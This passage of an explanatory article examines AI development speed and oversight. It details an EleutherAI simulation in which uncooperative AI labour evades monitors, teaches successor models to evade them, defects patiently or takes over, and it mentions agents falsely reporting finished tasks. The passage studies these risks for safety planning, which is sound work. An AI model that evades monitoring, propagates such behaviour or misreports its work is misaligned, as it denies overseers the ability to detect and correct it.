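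The effect on the ratio depends on which evidence the reviewer demands. If quick tests are enough, AI agents could write and update the case within days, and development would hardly slow down, but the rule would be only as good as the tests. If the reviewer demands real outcomes from the previous model, the developer has to wait for them however fast its research has become.

Suppose a developer trains for two months and then waits nine months for outcomes and analysis. If it works at twice its old pace, it makes as much progress in each 11-month cycle as four months of training used to produce. If AI later raises the pace to three times the original, that becomes six months' worth. The rule therefore limits how many times the developer can train without new evidence, but not how much the model can change each time. The reviewer would also have to limit the size of each change, perhaps by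 requiring training to stop at an agreed level of capability.

Reviewing also takes time. METR spent 12 weeks on the August report after Anthropic had finished writing it. For failures that nobody can safely observe, the reviewer would still have to judge the kind of argument that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. An unconvincing case could at least stop the next training run, which METR's criticism in May could not do.

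### Objections to slowing down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the industry to improve capabilities more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

Slowing down delays the benefits of better models along with the harm. If a new model would help doctors or scientists, people go without that help while they wait, much as patients would have lost years of life without early access to cancer drugs. This is a strong argument against holding back a narrow tool whose failures are mild and easy to reverse, but a weaker one against holding back a general model when one undetected fault could affect hundreds of millions of people.

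A company that slows down alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one. The most capable models would then come from a developer with the same feedback delays and perhaps worse checks. This objection applies much less to a joint slowdown, but each company would need a way to know that the others were complying.

Slowing capability research could also slow safety research, because the agents that found ways to reduce alignment failures were recent models. But a developer that stops training stronger models can still use its existing ones for safety work. How much safety progress it would lose depends on whether that work needs more capable agents or more time for results to arrive.

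The case for slowing down depends partly on how much AI research has accelerated, and that measurement is uncertain. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the 11-month delay in the savings example spans about 14 months of old-pace progress instead of 22, and detection and repair only need to become about twice as fast to make up for it. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its own pace within weeks, including how that pace compares with the limits in the company's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

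Any agreed limit on the pace would need a measurement that outsiders can check, and the redactions make that difficult. A limit would also give companies an incentive to hold down their measured growth on the index. They could do this without slowing down, by leaving their strongest models untested or not trying to get their best performance on the benchmarks.

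## A simulation of oversight competing with automated development

Faster research gives a developer less time to find each failure, but the AI agents that speed up development can also build monitors and write fixes. Adding up delays cannot show which effect is larger, partly because agents that misbehave may make later models harder to monitor. In 2026 EleutherAI built a simulation of these competing effects. Its main author, David Johnston, specified the simulation's structure, and AI systems did most of the derivations and programming.

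The simulation's central result is pessimistic, but in a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, Johnston calls the predictions "not at all robust". The simulation is more useful for identifying which assumptions the outcome depends on.

### Two pools of AI labour

EleutherAI divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour supports human oversight, while uncooperative labour undermines it, and each tends to produce successors that behave the same way. The division applies to tasks, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

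Behaviour counts as uncooperative if a mature enough re-audit of the unchanged model would flag it. This definition excludes harm that no audit would ever flag, which could include the bad savings advice.

People and cooperative agents sometimes produce uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls "leakage". For example, an engineer might write a training task that a model can pass by hiding an error, which teaches the next model to hide errors. Uncooperative labour can also reproduce itself, as when an agent adds training data that teaches its successor to evade monitors. EleutherAI's illustrated summary, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, attributes almost all of today's uncooperative behaviour to leakage.

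### Unfixed, fixed and unobserved problems

The model keeps track of three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour:

- b, problems that developers have documented but not fixed
- s, problems that they have fixed
- e, ways of failing that their monitoring does not cover

These give the observed fraction and the fixed fraction f:

observed fraction = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

f = s / (b + s + e)

Only the fixed fraction reduces uncooperative labour. A developer that documented every problem and fixed none would have an observed fraction of 100% and a fixed fraction of 0%.

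Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c the cooperative share (1 − u), h the amount of human labour divided by the amount of AI labour, and F the total new production. If people and AI are equally good at monitoring, as EleutherAI assumes in its central case, the stocks change as follows:

b′ = μ(c + h)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = ε + aμu/F − e

People and cooperative agents document problems at a rate set by μ, and developers fix documented problems at the rate ρ. Unobserved problems grow as systems become more complicated (ε) and as uncooperative agents develop ways to evade monitors. The parameter a measures how much evasion a unit of uncooperative labour produces relative to how much monitoring a unit of cooperative labour produces. The last term in each equation accounts for dilution, since existing work covers a smaller part of the whole as AI labour grows.

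The uncooperative share follows from three more equations:

G = k(c + h) + ru

F = c + h + ru − δfG

u′ = γ((1 − f)G/F − u)

G is the uncooperative labour that would appear without any fixes. It consists of leakage at rate k, plus what the uncooperative pool reproduces at rate r, where r = 1 means it reproduces as well as the cooperative pool. Fixes intercept a fraction f of G. A fraction δ of the intercepted labour is lost, as when a filter blocks an agent's output. The rest becomes cooperative, as when retraining removes a fault from an otherwise useful model. The turnover rate γ determines how quickly new production changes the make-up of the whole pool. The uncooperative share of the pool, u, rises whenever the uncooperative share of new production is larger than u.

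### Why the clock counts growth

A prime in these equations means change per unit of growth in AI labour. If A is the amount of AI labour and A₀ the amount at the start, the clock reads

σ = ln(A / A₀)

One unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7, or 1.44 doublings. EleutherAI's central estimate is one doubling every five months, so one unit takes about seven months.

This clock lets EleutherAI avoid predicting how fast automation will grow. Leaving turnover aside, suppose uncooperative labour grows at ΛA(1 − f)G and all AI labour grows at ΛAF, where Λ is the speed of development at that moment. The uncooperative share then changes over calendar time at the rate Λ((1 − f)G − uF), while the clock advances at ΛF. Dividing one by the other gives

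(1 − f)G/F − u

The speed Λ cancels only because the model assumes that monitoring and fixing speed up along with everything else. Fast and slow development therefore follow the same path and differ only in when they reach each point. In practice, some feedback on real outcomes does not speed up with development.

### One step with the published values

EleutherAI starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%. OpenAI's monitors had found deception in 4.8% of production traffic for o3 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Google DeepMind's Gram audits, which test whether agents sabotage simulated coding and research work, found rates of 2–3%. EleutherAI guesses that monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour, which puts the true rate at 5%.

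The fix rate ρ is about 1.27, based on the four-month halving of Anthropic's Petri scores and AI labour doubling every five months. In a steady state, ρ/(1 + ρ), or 56%, of the observed problems are fixed, so the fixed fraction of all problems is 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28. The other central values are k = 0.062, δ = 0.7, γ = 1.75 and r = 1.

The figures in this table come from putting the published values into the equations, and are not EleutherAI's own calculations. One case sets human labour at five times AI labour, as at the start of the simulation. The other makes human labour negligible and keeps the fixed fraction at 0.28.

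| | Human labour five times AI labour | Human labour negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage, k(c + h) | 0.062 × 5.95 = 0.369 | 0.062 × 0.95 = 0.059 |
| Uncooperative labour before fixes, G | 0.369 + 0.05 = 0.419 | 0.059 + 0.05 = 0.109 |
| After fixes, (1 − f)G | 0.72 × 0.419 = 0.302 | 0.72 × 0.109 = 0.078 |
| Total production, F | 6 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.419 = 5.918 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.109 = 0.979 |
| Uncooperative part of new production | 0.302 / 5.918 = 5.1% | 0.078 / 0.979 = 8.0% |
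| Change in u per unit of the clock | 1.75 × (0.051 − 0.05) ≈ 0.002 | 1.75 × (0.080 − 0.05) ≈ 0.05 |

The share is nearly flat at the start because EleutherAI, which had no direct measurement of leakage, assumed that today's share is roughly steady and solved for the leakage rate that would keep it there.

The rise in the right-hand column comes from the uncooperative pool reproducing itself. This adds only 0.6 points while people do most of the work, but 3.7 points once AI does nearly all of it. Leakage that escapes the fixes makes up 4% to 5% of new production in both columns, since EleutherAI assumes that people and cooperative agents leak at the same rate.

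### Where the share settles

If the fixed fraction stayed at 0.28, the equations would level off at an uncooperative share of about 16%. EleutherAI's simulation settles at about 25% because a larger uncooperative pool also produces more evasion. At that level, the equations give an observed fraction of about 34% and a fixed fraction of about 19%. The true share has risen fivefold since the start, but the observed rate has only a little more than tripled, from 2.5% to about 8.5%.

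EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk, but acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. On the central path, AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year, though nothing special happens at that point. After parity, the uncooperative share takes roughly 1.4 years to cross 10% and more than five years to cross 20%.

EleutherAI also looked for single changes that would keep the share below 10%:

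| What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central rate |
| Self-reproduction of uncooperative labour | About 30% weaker |
| Monitoring effort | About three times as much |
| Rate of fixing documented problems | About six times as fast |

Making today's models more cooperative starts the simulation with a smaller uncooperative share. This delays the rise but does not change the final outcome, because leakage keeps supplying new uncooperative labour.

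Faster fixing has diminishing returns because developers can fix only the problems they observe. At six times the central rate, they would have fixed 88% of observed problems instead of 56%. EleutherAI finds that even extremely fast fixing leaves a share of about 8%. A sixfold increase in monitoring helps more because it raises the number of problems that developers can fix.

EleutherAI concludes that developers should spend about three times as much on safety. This assumes that tripling spending would triple monitoring. In a separate calculation, EleutherAI considers it plausible that research output grows with the square root of effort. If the same is true of monitoring, tripling it would cost nine times as much.

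### What the observed rate can reveal

Developers cannot see u, but they can measure the observed rate, which is the observed fraction multiplied by u. To test how informative it is, EleutherAI ran 900 simulations with randomly drawn values for seven uncertain parameters. In 35% of them, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. The table shows how that figure changes with the observed rate:

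| Observed rate | Good outcomes, judged at parity | Good outcomes, judged when AI labour is five times human labour |
|---|---|---|
| At or below today's level | 60% | 79% |
| Above today's level | 29% | 22% |

A low rate at parity is a good sign but an uncommon one. For these percentages to average 35%, only about a fifth of the simulations can have had a low rate at that point. About two-thirds of the good outcomes must therefore have followed a high rate, so a developer that treated every increase as a sign of eventual failure would often be wrong.

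#### Good and bad paths that look the same

The same observed rate can come from very different amounts of misbehaviour, as with a monitor's flag rate for cheating. For example, the observed rate is 2.5% if 5% of labour is uncooperative and monitors cover half of it, but also if 25% is uncooperative and monitors cover a tenth of it.

Good and bad paths can also have similar observed rates as development continues. In one simulation, monitoring keeps up and the uncooperative share stays low. In another, the uncooperative share grows while the observed fraction shrinks, so the observed rate barely changes. EleutherAI found that for every good path, there was a bad path whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely.

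An observed rate of 20% means that at least 20% of labour is uncooperative, provided the monitor raises no false alarms. By parity, the observed rate in about a third of the simulations differed by more than a percentage point from the rate on every good path. A high observed rate can therefore rule out a good path, although a low one does not guarantee it.

#### Why a sudden change tends to show

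Until uncooperative agents have done the work needed to evade monitors better, the existing monitors catch their usual fraction of misbehaviour. If monitors cover half of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate of misbehaviour immediately jumps from 2.5% to 25%. If the share stays at 50%, evasion builds up in the equations until monitors cover only about a fifth of misbehaviour, and the observed rate falls to about 10%. EleutherAI calls this temporary peak a "hump".

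EleutherAI's own example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a new model called Agent-4 turns against its developers. EleutherAI represents this by raising leakage abruptly to 0.9, which produces a clear hump in the observed rate. It compares this with a gradual failure in which leakage has been about 0.47 all along. In the gradual case, almost 40% of AI labour is uncooperative today, monitors detect only 7% of the misbehaviour, and the takeover produces no obvious warning. EleutherAI considers 7% too low to be realistic and includes this case only to show what a smooth failure would look like.

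The hump depends on evasion accumulating gradually. A new model could instead be good at evasion from its first day, because general training had made it better at recognising tests. The observed fraction would then drop when the misbehaviour began, and the hump could be small or absent. peralice's tentative comparison of two Fable models suggests that sensitivity to tests can change considerably between releases.

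Johnston discusses a related problem, patient defection, where a model behaves well until it finds a valuable opportunity with a low risk of detection. He argues that such models would struggle to hold back monitoring research while most labour was cooperative. For example, a model that can sabotage only one piece of research in 50 probably cannot prevent a discovery that several teams could make. He does not claim that this rules out the problem.

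### Most misbehaviour does not reproduce itself

An agent that falsely claims to have finished a task is being uncooperative, but the lie usually doesn't make the next model more dishonest. EleutherAI nevertheless treats all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating. It acknowledges that this is untrue today and uses the assumption as a crude way to represent a future in which more misbehaviour spreads.

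The prediction depends heavily on how much misbehaviour is assumed to be self-propagating. EleutherAI reports that if only a tenth is, the uncooperative share, u, ends up at about 1.5%. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. Leakage drops to about 0.0062, and 72% of it escapes the fixes, adding about 0.0045 per unit of the clock before turnover. Fixes remove 28% of the pool over the same period, so the two balance when u is 0.0045/0.28, or 1.6%.

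The model could also err in the other direction, because it gives all uncooperative behaviour the same ability to spread. Suppose one half of it doubles every period and the other half shrinks by 50%. The faster-spreading behaviour then makes up 80% of the total after one period and 94% after two. The pool gets better at spreading although no individual behaviour has changed. EleutherAI suggests dividing each pool into several groups to capture this, but there is little evidence for setting the extra parameters.

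The outcome is also sensitive to small errors in the self-reproduction rate. According to Johnston, raising the rate by only 3–4% turns the 25% plateau into a full takeover. In the equations, when the share is 50% and the stocks have adjusted, fixes lower the share by only about 1.5 points per unit of the clock, so a slight advantage for uncooperative labour is enough to cancel their effect.

### Constant leakage

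Leakage also stays constant in the simulation, though it could rise as developers give models broader goals. An agent that has to pass a set of benchmarks has little reason to break the law, but honesty or caution may hinder one that has to increase a company's market share. EleutherAI replies that its estimates already come from tests with conflicting incentives, and that it has no strong reason to expect more capable models to handle such conflicts worse. At a leakage rate of 0.9, developers would need about 30 times the monitoring and fixing productivity to hold the share to just over 10%.

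Leakage could also fall if AI turned out to build AI more carefully than people do. Fluctuations in leakage raise the risk, because a bad period can do permanent damage while a good one brings little lasting benefit. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction vary by 20% over time, the share of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 25% and 29%, depending on how extreme the fluctuations were.

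### Estimates and guesses

Several other values have little evidence to support them. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative agents are twice as productive at evasion as cooperative ones are at monitoring, but says it has no strong reason to choose a factor of two over a factor of ten. Its value for the observed fraction draws on artificial monitoring tests, where catch rates ranged from about 30% to 90%, and on how often organisations detect cyberattacks themselves. The lost share δ has the least support, though changing it made little difference to the results.

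The 35% base rate depends on the range of self-reproduction rates EleutherAI chose to simulate, so it is not a measured chance of success. EleutherAI drew the rate uniformly from 0.85 to 1.35, which gave uncooperative labour an advantage in 70% of draws. About 63% of draws were above 1.035, roughly the point past which the central case ends in a takeover. A range centred on 1 would probably have produced noticeably more good outcomes.

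The starting point may also be out of date. EleutherAI assumes that AI currently speeds up developers by 20%, but The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Parity could therefore be much less than a year away.

The simulation omits false alarms. A reader of *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* objects that a rising number of detections is hard to interpret unless the false-alarm rate stays the same. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are uncooperative and a monitor catches 25 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 950, it adds 19 false alarms, and the share of tasks flagged is 4.4% instead of 2.5%.

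EleutherAI's published evidence for the model does not test these values well. The evidence is that old Claude models received worse scores in newer audits, but any model in which audits improve would predict the same thing. The model's prediction that observed misbehaviour will start to curve upward as AI takes over more development is more informative. If the model is right, researchers should also find misbehaviour passing from one AI model to the next.

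### If fixes do not speed up

The central case assumes that developers fix a constant fraction of documented problems per unit of growth. If development doubled in speed, AI labour would double every two and a half months. If known misbehaviour still took four months to halve, the fix rate ρ would fall from 1.27 to about 0.63. Developers would have fixed 39% of observed problems instead of 56%, which would lower the fixed fraction from 0.28 to 0.19 even if monitoring kept up.

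In EleutherAI's simulation, a fix rate below the central value leads to full takeover. The claim that the speed of development does not matter therefore holds only if correction speeds up by the same factor. The model also leaves out the delay before slow outcomes appear, such as the six months before the savings advice goes wrong.

### A policy that never changes

The simulation keeps the division of effort between safety and other work constant, however bad the observed rate becomes. Real developers and governments would probably react. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after the 2026 intrusions. The 25% plateau is therefore a forecast for a world in which developers and governments don't react to the observed rate. A large uncooperative pool might also fight back in ways that the simulation leaves out, so EleutherAI considers its equations less informative once the share exceeds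 10%.

Johnston would like to use a better version of the model to decide when to react. His proposal has a green zone, where risk is low and measurements are reliable, an orange zone, where developers must act to return to the green zone, and a red zone, where the measurements may no longer be trustworthy. The proposal works only if AI development starts in the green zone and developers can measure and respond before it passes through the orange zone.

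The time available varies widely between simulations. Among those that ended with an uncooperative share above 20%, the median simulation crossed that level about 1.4 years after parity, but the fastest tenth crossed it around parity, about a year after the start. An 11-month feedback delay, as in the savings example, would use up nearly all of that year.
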